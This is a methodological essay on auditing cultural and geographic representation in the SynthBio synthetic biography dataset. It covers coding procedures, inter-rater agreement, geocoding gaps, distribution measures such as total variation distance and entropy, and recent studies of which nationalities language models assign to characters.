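A repeat audit could work from the public SynthBio dataset, which lists each person's type, attributes and biographies. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, organise such audits around who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. SynthBio's nationalities are largely known and its institutions are easy to list, so the audit has to find out which institutions go with which nationalities. Díaz and colleagues also have auditors record how they will respond to each result. For SynthBio, they could correct individual infoboxes, drop an attribute from the dataset, or change nothing.

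The auditors would start with the infoboxes of people with non-Western nationalities, since the definition of a mismatch used here excludes Westerners. They could sort these by region and type of person, then draw about 330 at random, with roughly 55 from each of six regions: Africa, the Middle East, South Asia, East and Southeast Asia, Latin America, and Eastern Europe with Central Asia. Some combinations of region and type won't exist, because each type has only five countries. If 20% of a region's sample had mismatches, the confidence interval would run from about 12% to 32%. A sample this size could reveal a region with a severe problem, but it wouldn't be enough to rank the six.

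Equal samples over-represent the smaller regions, so the overall rate has to give each region its true weight:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₆p₆

Each W is a region's share of the non-Western people in SynthBio, and each p is the rate in that region's sample. The weighting slightly widens the overall margin of error, to a little over five percentage points in the worst case.

The coders would then record the country of every university, employer, award and team. SynthBio's templates limit where they can look:

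| Type | University | Employer or service | Award or honour | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical artist | Education | Label | Awards | None |
| Sportsperson | Education, college team | None | None | Country, national team |
| Scientist | Alma mater | Institutions | Awards | None |
| Writer | Alma mater, education | None | Awards | None |
| Artist | Alma mater | None | Awards, elected | None |
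| Spy | Alma mater | Agency, allegiance | None | None |
| Theologian | Alma mater | None | None | None |
| Mountaineer | None | None | None | None |

Mountaineers make up an eighth of the planned dataset, and their attributes, such as "notable ascents" and "partnerships", don't include a university or a prize. Counting them as people without a Western university would artificially lower the rate of Western universities. The same applies to any field that the model or a rater left blank. Suppose that 165 of the 330 people have an award and 33 of those awards are unexplained Western ones. The rate is 20% of the people with an award, but dividing by all 330 people would halve it to 10%.

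For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people from 71 places in India to mark errors in 540 stories set in the country and written by six models. Llama 3.3 averaged 3.5 errors per story and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.9. But Llama's stories averaged only about 46 culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and customs, while Gemini's averaged 87. Llama got 8.6% of its items wrong and Gemini 4.5%. Llama made fewer errors per story partly because its stories included fewer of these items.

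Coding should take two steps, because finding where a university is and judging whether someone would plausibly have gone there are different tasks. In the first step, a coder sees only the names of the institutions, not the person's nationality, and records the country of each. This prevents the coder from looking harder for Western links in a Korean's record than in a Brazilian's. In the second step, someone with local knowledge sees the whole record and marks each Western detail as explained, unexplained or uncertain.

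Both steps need written rules for awkward cases. The American University of Beirut is Lebanese if coders classify institutions by location, but might not be if they classify them by origin. A biography may say that a Congolese theologian studied in Paris without mentioning that France ruled her country at the time, which explains why she studied there. The coders could practise on records like these before they start, and the published results should include totals with and without the uncertain cases counted as mismatches.

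Two coders should work independently on every record and report how often they agree before they discuss anything. Simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 records as mismatches but have only five of those in common. They agree on 90 records, mostly because both left them unmarked. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

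Two coders who each marked 10% of records at random would agree 82% of the time. These coders agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters in a repeat audit are unlikely to agree closely. Yuan and colleagues had three raters check which of an infobox's attributes each biography mentioned, a task that needs only careful reading. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52 for SynthBio and 0.47 for WikiBio. Deciding whether a Western detail needs an explanation is harder than that, and harder than the SynthBio audit's other task, finding pronoun errors. For example, the biography of Susanne Strasser, who is non-binary, uses "they" and "her" for Strasser in the same sentence, which any fluent reader can see without knowing anything about Austria.

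### Who can judge, and compared with whom?

Annotators need quite local knowledge to catch cultural errors. Bhagat and colleagues found about one more error per story in stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people than in those set in cities of over a million. A coder from Delhi might miss many of those errors. But using so many specialists makes the results harder to interpret. Each annotator read five stories written for their own region, apparently with nobody else reading the same ones, so a strict annotator and a badly written set of stories would look alike in the results. The study's headline figure, that 88% of the stories contained a misrepresentation, also includes spelling and logical errors, so it doesn't measure cultural mistakes alone.

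*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used fewer people and had them read much more. Nineteen representatives of five African communities assessed 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, about 40 for each community. A model filled in the profiles behind the stories one attribute at a time, much like in SynthBio. But researchers from the communities checked those profiles for plausibility before the models wrote any stories. SynthBio's raters in Hyderabad could not have done the same for profiles of Andorrans and Costa Ricans.

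The representatives trained on 20 practice stories for a week and then worked alone. They later met to discuss the stories they had disagreed on, and could keep or change their judgements. SynthBio's coders could do the same, as long as they also published their first answers. The study produced 18,805 individual annotations, but these came from 19 people, so the large number doesn't make the findings representative of all Luo or Hausa speakers.

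Using a language model as the second coder would be far cheaper. Ochieng and colleagues tried this with five models, giving them the same 0–100 scale as the representatives. For the Luo stories, the models' scores followed the representatives' closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 (the maximum is 1). For the Xhosa stories, no model's correlation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives'.

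Without the local readers, nobody would have known that the models' scores were usable for one community and badly inflated for another. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to check that for each community too. In a repeat audit of SynthBio, a model could reasonably look up where universities are, with a person checking a sample of its answers. Local coders should still judge whether a detail needs explaining, at least until a model has matched their judgements on records from the same region. At ten minutes per record, two people each coding 330 records would need 110 hours in total, which is manageable for a research group.

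A mismatch rate of 20% would still need a comparison group, because real people also study, work and serve abroad. The coders therefore need to apply the same rules to real people of the same nationality and occupation, born around the same time. With 330 fictional people and 330 real ones, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine percentage points if the rates are near 20%.

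In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States six questions about themselves, then had three models answer the same questions as characters with the same demographic details. Words such as "heritage" and "vibrant" were prominent in the models' answers for several minority groups, while the real people from those groups wrote mostly about work, family and things they liked. Some people do talk about their heritage, so the human answers were needed to judge whether the models overemphasized it. The researchers also recruited extra people from small groups, including 22 American Indians and Alaska Natives, to allow comparisons with other groups. Their multiracial group had only six people, which is too few for much of a comparison.

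WikiBio is the obvious source of real people to compare with SynthBio's, but it has too few people in some occupations. Mountaineers make up 0.009% of it, or about 66 people worldwide, and spies and theologians number roughly 200 each. A matched comparison is realistic only for musicians, athletes, scientists, writers and artists.

The real people in WikiBio may have more Western ties than their colleagues at home. A Kenyan scientist, for example, probably has a better chance of an English Wikipedia article if she has worked in Britain or won an American prize. If SynthBio's people have even more Western ties than WikiBio's, that is strong evidence of a problem. If the two rates are similar, the audit can't rule out a problem, and the coders would need another comparison, such as the members of a national academy or the winners of a national book prize.

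### What reading finds that counting misses

The audit described above would find misplaced Western details, but it would miss errors that don't involve any. For example, a coder recording countries would mark the two novels attributed to Tacettin Güntekin as Turkish, and only someone who knew the books would realise that other people wrote them.

Researchers often use purposive sampling, which means choosing people or records for what they might reveal. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, with 37 participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Local partners helped choose people from different religions, regions and social groups. Each participant wrote prompts for images of their own culture and judged the results alone, then joined a four-hour workshop to discuss them.

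The participants noticed gaps in the set of images that weren't errors in any single image. One Sri Lankan pointed out that none of the images showed beaches, although the country is an island, or post offices or railway stations. Another noted the lack of native trees. In biographies, the equivalent might be a set of Kenyan scientists none of whom ever worked at a Kenyan research institute. A coder who read the biographies one at a time would find nothing wrong to mark. Such a gap is easy to count, but only after a reader has noticed it.

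Participants also objected to accurate details. Men in Pakistan do wear beards, but when every man in the images had one, participants saw a Western idea of Pakistan. In the early part of their study, Bhagat and colleagues heard similar complaints from Indian readers about filter coffee and jasmine in stories set in South India. One participant said of such stories, "I would say the writer is not from India." None of these details is Western, so an audit that only looked for mismatches would count them all as successes.

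The two methods work well in sequence. Bhagat and colleagues first drew seven categories of error from comments on the stories by nine people in focus groups and fifteen in individual sessions. The 108 annotators then used those categories to count errors. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues noticed the emphasis on race by reading the personas closely, then checked it with word statistics. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) had residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, as well as blind and low-vision people in Britain, help define what makes an image culturally appropriate before anyone automated the scoring.

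On this view, the SynthBio audit was a sensible first half, and it lacks the second half, a count based on a random sample.

Counting can't settle every disagreement, because some disagreements are about what good representation would be. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, researchers coded 20 remarks about the need for community knowledge to find harms and 11 about disagreement over what is biased. In Qadri and colleagues' workshop in Pakistan, one participant thought that images of women in traditional dress represented the culture better than images of a small minority in Western clothes. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from what he called a modern society. Those two could have a low kappa even if both coded carefully, so an audit should publish their separate answers alongside the average.

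## How is geographic diversity measured against WikiBio?

The evidence that SynthBio is more geographically diverse than WikiBio is a single chart of birthplaces. Yuan and colleagues identified the continent of the "birth place" listed in each infobox, then plotted each continent's share of the two datasets beside its share of the world's population. They don't state any of the shares in the text, but they conclude that SynthBio's people come from "a wider variety of countries" than WikiBio's.

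The claim is almost certainly false if taken literally, because SynthBio has only 40 nationalities and WikiBio's people must come from far more countries. It makes more sense if it means that SynthBio spreads its people more evenly across countries.

### From a place name to a continent

An infobox gives a birthplace as ordinary text, such as "Mannheim". A geocoder, the kind of software that finds an address on an online map, turns that text into coordinates or a country, which are then used to identify the continent. Yuan and colleagues couldn't identify a continent for 23% of WikiBio's infoboxes and 8% of SynthBio's, either because the infobox had no birthplace or because the geocoder couldn't interpret the one given.

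Those percentages don't include places that the geocoder put on the wrong continent. Three of the four records printed in the paper have birthplaces that could cause trouble:

- Mari Rami, the Andorran novelist, comes from "Andorra, United States", which a geocoder would probably place in North America.
- Alvaro Ochoa comes from "Grecia, Puntarenas, Costa Rica". Grecia is a real Costa Rican town, though in another province, and its name is also the Spanish word for Greece. The country name should prevent a mistake here, but "Grecia" alone might not.
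- Tacettin Güntekin comes from Istanbul, which lies on two continents. The city's usual coordinates are on the European side, but the United Nations classes Turkey as Asian.

Random geocoding errors would mostly blur the differences between continents, but a consistent bias would be worse. Many American towns share names with places abroad, such as Paris, Athens and Lebanon, so a geocoder that favours American matches would make both datasets look more North American than they are.

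Yuan and colleagues don't mention checking the geocoding results by hand. In *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) ran birthplaces through two geocoding services, then corrected the errors manually. Their dataset covers 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia. SynthBio is small enough to check the same way, and checking a few hundred random records from WikiBio would give a fair idea of how often the geocoder made errors on that dataset.

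### The people with no continent

Missing birthplaces limit how much anyone can conclude from the chart, and the limits are easy to calculate. Let s be a continent's share among the people whose continent is known, and m the proportion of people whose continent is unknown. The true share must lie between these two values:

lowest possible share = (1 − m) × s

highest possible share = (1 − m) × s + m

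The lower value assumes that none of the missing people come from that continent, and the higher one that they all do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that North Americans make up 50% of the located people in WikiBio and 10% of those in SynthBio. Their true share is then between 38.5% and 61.5% in WikiBio, and between 9.2% and 17.2% in SynthBio, so WikiBio has the larger share wherever the people without a known location come from. If the shares among located people were instead 30% and 20%, the ranges would be 23.1% to 46.1% and 18.4% to 26.4%. These ranges overlap, so the people without a known location could in principle reverse the comparison.

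Those are worst cases, since the missing people are unlikely to all come from one continent, but they are also unlikely to be a random sample. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined about 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the database of machine-readable facts that supports Wikipedia. A statistical test ruled out birthplaces and citizenships being missing completely at random. In follow-up regressions, the gaps seemed to depend on other recorded details, including a person's gender and the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about them.

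If gaps in the birthplace data depend only on recorded details, an analyst can correct for them by giving extra weight to similar people whose birthplaces are known. That doesn't work if the gaps depend on the birthplace itself, for instance because a geocoder fails to recognise villages in Nepal. Kronk notes that regressions can't tell the two cases apart, because that would require the missing data.

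Failed lookups are a serious problem even in a well-organised database. Kronk tried to sort birthplaces into urban and rural, but more than a fifth of the recorded birthplaces had no coordinates or couldn't be classified. Of the rest, only 2.5% were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world population. Some of that gap may be real, and some may be due to villages without coordinates.

According to *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, one analysis of artists found that Western artists typically had four times as many recorded facts as non-Western ones. If WikiBio has the same pattern, its missing birthplaces belong disproportionately to people from outside the West. The chart would then make WikiBio look more Western than it is and exaggerate SynthBio's advantage.

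SynthBio's gaps probably have different causes from WikiBio's. Few birthplaces should be blank, because the language model was asked to give one for every person. But the raters were allowed to keep invented towns, and a geocoder can place one only if the infobox also names a real region or country.

A second source can fill some of the gaps for real people, but there is nowhere else to look up a fictional person's birthplace. Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022) combined Wikidata with seven language editions of Wikipedia in *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*. This yielded 17% more citizenships but under 3% more birth dates, which suggests that geographic details are less complete than dates.

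Another option is to show "unknown" as a separate group. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) did this in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, in one of two tasks for scoring search systems on how fairly they displayed Wikipedia articles about different regions. World population figures have no "unknown" category, so the researchers had to take its target size from the articles. A chart like SynthBio's would need only an extra bar.

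### Birthplace, nationality or citizenship?

Most of WikiBio's infoboxes don't list a nationality, though it seems the more natural thing to compare because SynthBio's makers controlled it. For *Born Differently Makes a Difference*, Fang, Dinesh and colleagues (2024) kept only infoboxes with both a name and a nationality, which left 105,469 from WikiBio's training portion. That is about 18% of the 582,659 infoboxes listed for that portion in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A comparison by nationality would therefore leave out more than four-fifths of WikiBio, compared with less than a quarter for birthplace.

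People who moved between countries might also be overrepresented among the 18%, because Wikipedia's editors have less reason to enter a nationality when the birthplace makes it obvious. Nobody seems to have checked this.

Birthplace is also a better measure for SynthBio because it reflects what the language model did. The code picked the nationalities, so a chart of them would show little more than that selection.

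The main weakness of counting birthplaces is that people move. Yu and colleagues ask whether Neruda, Picasso or Hemingway would be as famous if they hadn't taken part in the Parisian art scene, yet a dataset of birthplaces links none of them to France. Athletes who move to the strongest leagues present the same problem. A count of birthplaces will therefore miss many Western ties of people born elsewhere, whether real or fictional.

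Citizenship is a legal status, and some people have two or none. It is also unclear what share of people on Wikidata have a recorded citizenship. Ekstrand and colleagues report 74%, while Kronk's figure from August 2026 is 38%. The lower figure is doubtful because Kronk's counts imply that people with a recorded citizenship have more than two on average.

Alibek Kulibaliev, a fictional wrestler in SynthBio whose record Fang and colleagues print, shows how much the choice can matter. His nationality is Kyrgyzstani and he was born in Kyrgyzstan, but his citizenship is Russian and his degree is from a university in Ukraine. He would count as Asian by nationality or birthplace, but European by citizenship. This mix is possible because he was born in 1947, when all three countries were part of the Soviet Union.

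Changing borders also make it hard to assign real people to countries. Yu and colleagues assigned everyone to a present-day country, so a person born in Soviet Moscow counts as Russian. They did this partly because no geocoding service covered historical borders. Grouping people by continent reduces the problem, because most border changes leave a birthplace on the same continent.

### Continents hide a lot

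Counts by continent also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Fang and colleagues put 16 of SynthBio's 40 nationalities in Europe, including Turkish, Georgian and Greenlandic. The United Nations places Turkey and Georgia in Western Asia and Greenland in Northern America, which leaves 13 in Europe. Many maps include Costa Rica, Guatemala and the Caribbean in North America, but the United Nations groups them with Latin America and uses "Northern America" for the United States, Canada and a few small territories.

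None of these regions is the same as the West. Of the 13 European nationalities, seven are Western European (German, Andorran, French, British, Swedish, Swiss and Austrian) and six are not, including Albanian and Russian. A chart's bar for Europe therefore combines Western and non-Western people, whose details this comparison should treat differently. Adding Americans brings the Western total to eight of the 40 nationalities, or nine if Greenlanders count as Western.

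SynthBio looks less diverse when counted by country than by continent. Its list of nationalities leaves out Indians, Pakistanis, Nigerians and Mexicans, and more than half of the world's people live in countries that aren't on it. Andorrans made up about 2.5% of the planned infoboxes, roughly 2,500 times their share of the world's population. A researcher who tests a model on SynthBio's scientists is testing it on only five nationalities, however balanced the whole dataset looks by continent.

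Among the real people in Kronk's data, Norway accounts for 3.4% of citizenship entries, about 50 times its share of the world's population. The United States accounts for 9.5%, a little over twice its population share, and Indonesia's 4.1% is close to proportionate. A chart by continent would hide these figures by combining Norway with Albania and Indonesia with India.

### Choosing the reference

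Yuan and colleagues' chart uses world population as its reference, which is reasonable for checking whether a dataset resembles humanity. But they used modern population figures for people born between 1850 and 2000. Europe had roughly a quarter of the world's people around 1900 and has about 9% now, so a fictional population from that period should include a larger share of Europeans than today's world does.

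Wikipedia's skew remains even when its biographies are compared with population figures from the right period. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* reports on 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who have biographies in at least two language editions. Of these, 77.9% lived in Europe or North America, which had less than 19% of the world's population in 1820.

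The skew is still large in recent data. Kronk found that "Western Europe and North America" accounted for about 53% of citizenship entries but 14% of the world's population. All of Europe, the United States and Canada together have about that share of the population, so the category probably includes Eastern Europe. Kronk reports a ratio of 5.5, but the two shares give 3.8.

Older work on Wikipedia supports this. The Oxford Internet Institute mapped the places mentioned in biographical articles written in several Western European languages and found them concentrated in the United States and Western Europe. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that articles in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese seldom mention people born outside Europe and North America, but acknowledged that nobody knows what a fair percentage would be.

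No neutral list of real notable people exists to replace world population as the baseline, though such a list would suit SynthBio, which imitates an encyclopaedia. WikiBio comes only from the English Wikipedia, which has no article on about a third of the 2.29 million people in Laouenan and colleagues' main database. Most of those missing have a local reputation, and the English edition includes 99.7% of the people with articles in at least 14 languages. Adding other languages wouldn't necessarily make the list less Western, since the German edition alone contributed about 341,000 people who weren't in the English one.

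Occupation also complicates the comparison. Yuan and colleagues counted about 26,000 Wikipedia infoboxes for baseball players and 25,000 for players in the US National Football League. SynthBio has neither category, only a general one for sportspeople. Some of WikiBio's North American skew may therefore come from sports that SynthBio doesn't single out. Cricketers, with about 31,000 infoboxes, would partly offset this, since many are South Asian.

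Pantheon shows how much a dataset's inclusion rule matters. It has over 1,000 soccer players but only one American football player, O.J. Simpson, because the others weren't known in enough languages. A fairer comparison with SynthBio would calculate WikiBio's continent shares separately for each of the eight types of people, then average them with equal weight. Any remaining difference couldn't be due to WikiBio's different mix of types.

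A reasonable total for a continent may still be misleading for one occupation. In *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told SciDev.Net that Africa accounts for around 10% of articles but that less than 1% cover science and technology. These figures cover all articles, not only biographies, but Africa's share of the whole encyclopaedia is still a poor reference for fictional African scientists.

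Ekstrand and colleagues knew of no good data on how Wikipedia would look without bias in the encyclopaedia or in society. If they had used the existing articles as the target, they would have rewarded systems for reproducing the skew. An equal share for every group would have ignored real differences in how relevant the articles were. They compromised by averaging two distributions:

target share = ½ × (share of relevant existing articles + share of world population)

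This is sensible for a search system, which can only display articles that exist, but less suitable for fictional people, whose makers can invent any number of them from Kenya or any other country.

SynthBio's method wouldn't have given each continent an equal share even if raters had kept every record. The code picked countries at random, so a continent's expected share depends on how many countries it has. Africa has more than 50, while Northern America has only two sovereign states. Yuan and colleagues sometimes write as if the target were a uniform distribution, and they say SynthBio's distributions aren't perfectly uniform because raters discarded some records.

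Geographic diversity could also be measured against what readers look for. *Filling in the Blanks?* describes research in which Wikidata's gap between richer and poorer countries was larger than users' information needs would suggest. This finding counters the objection that Wikipedia merely reflects its readers' interests. Reader demand has a drawback as a target, though, because people rarely search for someone they've never had a chance to hear of.

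### Three ways to put a number on it

Once someone has chosen a reference, they need a way to measure the difference. Let pᵢ be region i's share of the dataset and qᵢ its share of the reference. The simplest measure is the share ratio:

share ratio = pᵢ / qᵢ

A ratio of 1 means that the region has exactly its reference share, and 2 means twice that share. Kronk treats anything below 0.5 or above 2 as a severe disparity. The ratio shows which regions are overrepresented, but it can be very large for small places, as it is for Andorra.

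Total variation distance combines all the regions into one number:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

The vertical bars mean the size of each difference, ignoring its sign. The result runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no region in common. It equals the share of people in the dataset whose region would have to change for the dataset to match the reference.

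Entropy measures how evenly a dataset is spread over its regions:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a region with no people adds nothing. Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so researchers often convert it into an effective number, e^H. For geography, this is the number of equally large regions that would produce the same entropy. It is 5 for five equal regions and 1 if everyone comes from one region. Yu and colleagues apply the same conversion to Wikipedia's language editions, to discount people whose readers are concentrated in a few languages.

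The invented dataset below heavily overrepresents the West. The world shares are rounded and leave out Oceania, which has under 1% of the world's people.

| Region | World | Dataset | Difference (percentage points) | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 15% | −44 | 0.25 |
| Africa | 19% | 5% | −14 | 0.26 |
| Europe | 9% | 35% | +26 | 3.9 |
| Latin America | 8% | 5% | −3 | 0.63 |
| Northern America | 5% | 40% | +35 | 8 |

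The absolute differences add up to 122 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.61. This means 61% of the people in the dataset would have to come from a different region for it to match the world's population. Northern America's share of the dataset is eight times its share of the world's population, and Asia's is a quarter of its share.

Entropy, by contrast, makes the skewed dataset look more diverse than the world's population. The effective number of regions is about 3.7 for the dataset and 3.3 for the world. The world's distribution is uneven because most people live in Asia. The dataset is more even because it shifts some of Asia's share to Europe and Northern America.

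Entropy depends only on the sizes of the regional shares, not on which region has which share. If Northern America had 59% of the world's population, Europe 19%, Asia 9%, Latin America 8% and Africa 5%, the effective number would still be 3.3, as it is for the real world. Entropy alone therefore can't detect a Western skew. It can show that a dataset isn't concentrated in one region, but a paper that reports only an entropy score hasn't shown that the people in its dataset resemble any real population.

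Entropy in effect compares a dataset with the uniform distribution, and total variation distance has the same problem when the uniform distribution is its reference. If every region's target is 20%, the distance is 0.35 for the skewed dataset and 0.39 for the world. Under Ekstrand and colleagues' compromise, if the invented dataset stood for the existing articles, the target for Northern America would be 22.5%. The dataset's distance from the target would halve, from 0.61 to about 0.31, without any change to its contents.

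Distance can also mislead, even with world population as the reference. A dataset containing only Asian people has a distance of 0.41, which makes it closer to the world population than the invented dataset. The ratios matter most for a claim about Western skew, and a single ratio for the whole West would be more direct than any score by continent.

Applying these measures to SynthBio's list of 40 nationalities gives a rough idea of its design. If each nationality has the same number of people, the shares by United Nations region, with Samoa added to Asia, are 35% for Asia, 32.5% for Europe, 15% for Africa, 12.5% for Latin America and 5% for Northern America. The distance from world population is 0.28, and the effective number of regions is 4.2. Europe's ratio is 3.6 and Northern America's is 1. By this estimate, a fifth of SynthBio's people are Western, about twice the world's share, and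 the excess is European rather than American. Measured by country, the distance would be above 0.5, because more than half of the world's people live in countries that aren't on the list.

The assumption of equal numbers may be wrong. All six nationalities in the printed few-shot examples are on the list, and some could be there because of a single handwritten record rather than 70 planned ones. Four of those six are Asian, so Asia's real share may be lower. The estimate also describes nationalities, while Yuan and colleagues charted birthplaces, which the model sometimes put in unrelated countries. Anyone could replace the estimate with a count from the public dataset.

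### What a balanced birthplace leaves out

Each of these measures describes only one attribute at a time. Consider a dataset of 100 fictional graduates, 10 born in the West and 90 elsewhere, whose birthplaces exactly match the world's population. The distance for birthplaces is 0. If all 10 Westerners and 45 of the others studied at Western universities, more than half of the degrees would be Western, but the birthplace data wouldn't show this. If only a tenth of comparable real people from outside the West had studied at Western universities, the dataset would have 36 more Western degrees than it should.

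The same applies to prizes, employers and national teams. Yuan and colleagues' chart and the fairness audit are therefore compatible. SynthBio could be much more diverse than WikiBio in people's birthplaces and still be too Western in the rest of their biographies.

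## Do current models still make people Western when nationality is left open?

Models still favour some countries heavily when a prompt leaves nationality open, but "Western" describes the pattern poorly. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models released up to early 2026. In the English stories, a third of the characters with a known origin came from North America, which has about 5% of the world's people. Only 4% came from Europe, though, and prompts in other languages mostly produced characters from places where those languages have many speakers.

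It is hard to ask a model to invent a person without hinting at where they come from. The language of the prompt is a hint, and so is mentioning a religion or asking for a "plausible" country. Studies differ a lot in how strongly their prompts hint at origin, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

### Personas made from personality tests

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave each model one person's true-or-false answers at a time from a 24-question personality test, with questions such as "Are you a worrier?" They asked the model for a realistic biography and a completed form with fields including name, age, race, occupation and location. Nothing in the test mentions a country. Five models from 2024 each went through 826 sets of answers ten times, producing 41,300 personas in total.

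Most of these people lived in large American cities such as Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and London is the only location outside the United States the paper mentions. Four of the five models made at least 88% of their people white, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62% white and 35% Asian. No model made more than 1% of its people Black. These shares barely changed between runs, so rerunning the prompt wouldn't have produced a more varied population.

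Amidei and colleagues left out the table of locations to save space and because the results hardly differed between models, so "mostly" could mean 60% or 99%. The paper prints seven personas in full. Six live in American cities and one lives in an unspecified "urban area". One of the six, an accountant in Minneapolis, has a location listed as "Other", so the unpublished table might undercount Americans.

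The test answers came from GPT-4o, which had filled in the questionnaire while imitating a real group of Spanish university students aged about 19. The five models received only the answers, so leaving out Spain was not an error. But the form may have biased them towards the United States, since an English form with boxes for race and political orientation looks rather American. Nobody repeated the exercise with a different form or in another language.

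### Stories in ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues used longer prompts that fixed one of 79 facts about the main character, such as being retired, Hindu or from Oceania. Each prompt also put the character in one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to the hospital, so each model wrote 2,844 stories in every language. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three smaller language models then read each story and recorded the main character's region of origin by majority vote, or "unknown" if they disagreed or found no evidence.

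The results below combine all 23 models and leave out characters of unknown origin. Latin America includes Mexico, and Europe includes Russia and Ukraine.

| Prompt language | Most common origin | Second most common origin | North American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin America, 37.4% | North America, 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chinese | Eastern Asia, 46.9% | North America, 17.4% | 17.4% |
| French | Europe, 31.1% | Northern Africa, 24.1% | 8.5% |
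| Spanish | Latin America, 66.7% | Europe, 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Arabic | Middle East, 47.5% | Northern Africa, 24.9% | 6.6% |
| Italian | Europe, 59.1% | Latin America, 11.0% | 3.9% |
| Ukrainian | Europe, 77.7% | Latin America, 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Dutch | Europe, 46.6% | Northern Africa, 14.8% | 2.7% |
| Hindi | Southern Asia, 83.6% | North America, 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Portuguese | Latin America, 79.5% | Southern Asia, 3.0% | 2.4% |

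Most of these rows seem reasonable given where each language is spoken. Spanish prompts produced about seven Latin Americans for every European, which roughly matches where Spanish speakers live, since only about a tenth of them are in Spain. French prompts produced slightly more Africans than Europeans, counting both North Africans and the 10.1% from sub-Saharan Africa. Some of those African characters may be immigrants in France, but many French speakers also live in Africa.

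Chinese is the main exception. Fewer than half of the characters in Chinese stories came from Eastern Asia, and 17.4% came from North America, where very few Chinese speakers live. This is the best evidence in the table that models may lean towards the United States even outside English.

None of the ten languages is from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. Testing Swahili would show whether prompts in it produce East African characters as reliably as Hindi prompts produce South Asian ones. Models have seen much less Swahili text than Hindi text, so they might associate the language less strongly with its speakers and produce more American characters.

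### Taking out the stories with a fixed origin

Eleven of the 79 facts are regions of origin, so the prompt set where the character came from in about 14% of the stories. The published percentages seem to include these stories, because every region has at least 1.1% in every language, even Oceania in the Hindi stories. A region that appeared only when the prompt required it would make up 1/79 of all stories, or about 1.3%. Excluding characters of unknown origin raises that share slightly, which fits the 1.5% that Oceania and Central Asia each have in English.

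If the prompts forced 1.5% of the English characters into each region, the shares among the remaining characters are:

open share = (published share − 1.5%) / (100% − 11 × 1.5%)

With the fixed origins removed, the shares are 43% for Latin America, 38% for North America and 3% for Europe, so the lean towards the Americas is slightly stronger.

The formula can't remove weaker hints. A prompt about a Hindu strongly suggests a South Asian, so the unprompted share of South Asians in English is probably lower than the formula's 6%. Another situation, applying for food stamps, involves an American programme, but it affects only one story in 36, too few to explain why the Americas dominate.

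### An American default in English

Westerners make up at most 39% of the characters in the English stories, even if everyone from Europe and Oceania counts as Western. Europe, North America and Oceania together have about 15% of the world's people, so by this standard English prompts still produce more than twice as many Westerners as their share of the population would predict. But nearly all of these characters are North American. Europeans appear at less than half their share of the world's population, and people from Oceania appear no more often than the prompts forced.

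Britons, Irish people and Australians therefore appear almost as rarely as Nigerians. The models in effect treat English as the language of the United States, although far more people speak it elsewhere. World population is arguably the wrong reference for a prompt in Hindi or Ukrainian, because the user probably expects a character from India or Ukraine. An English prompt could come from Lagos, Delhi, Leeds or Chicago, so it is harder to tell what the user expects.

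Many of the Latin American characters are probably immigrants in the United States, so their large share is weaker evidence against this American default than it seems. The study recorded where characters came from, which may not be where their stories take place. Le Jeune and colleagues report that about 46% of Christian characters in the English stories were Latin American and 47.5% were immigrants, while only 27.6% were native-born citizens. They describe the typical Christian in these stories as a working-class Latin American immigrant.

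The prompt probably encouraged immigrant characters. It asked for about 200 words that reveal details such as the character's ethnicity, geographic origin and immigration status, and an immigrant gives a writer much more to reveal on these points than someone born in Ohio. Nguyen and colleagues analysed stories whose prompts called the characters American and didn't ask about their background. Among the stories without a power imbalance, fewer than one in a thousand portrayed an immigrant. Those models were also older, but a gap that large suggests that the request matters a great deal.

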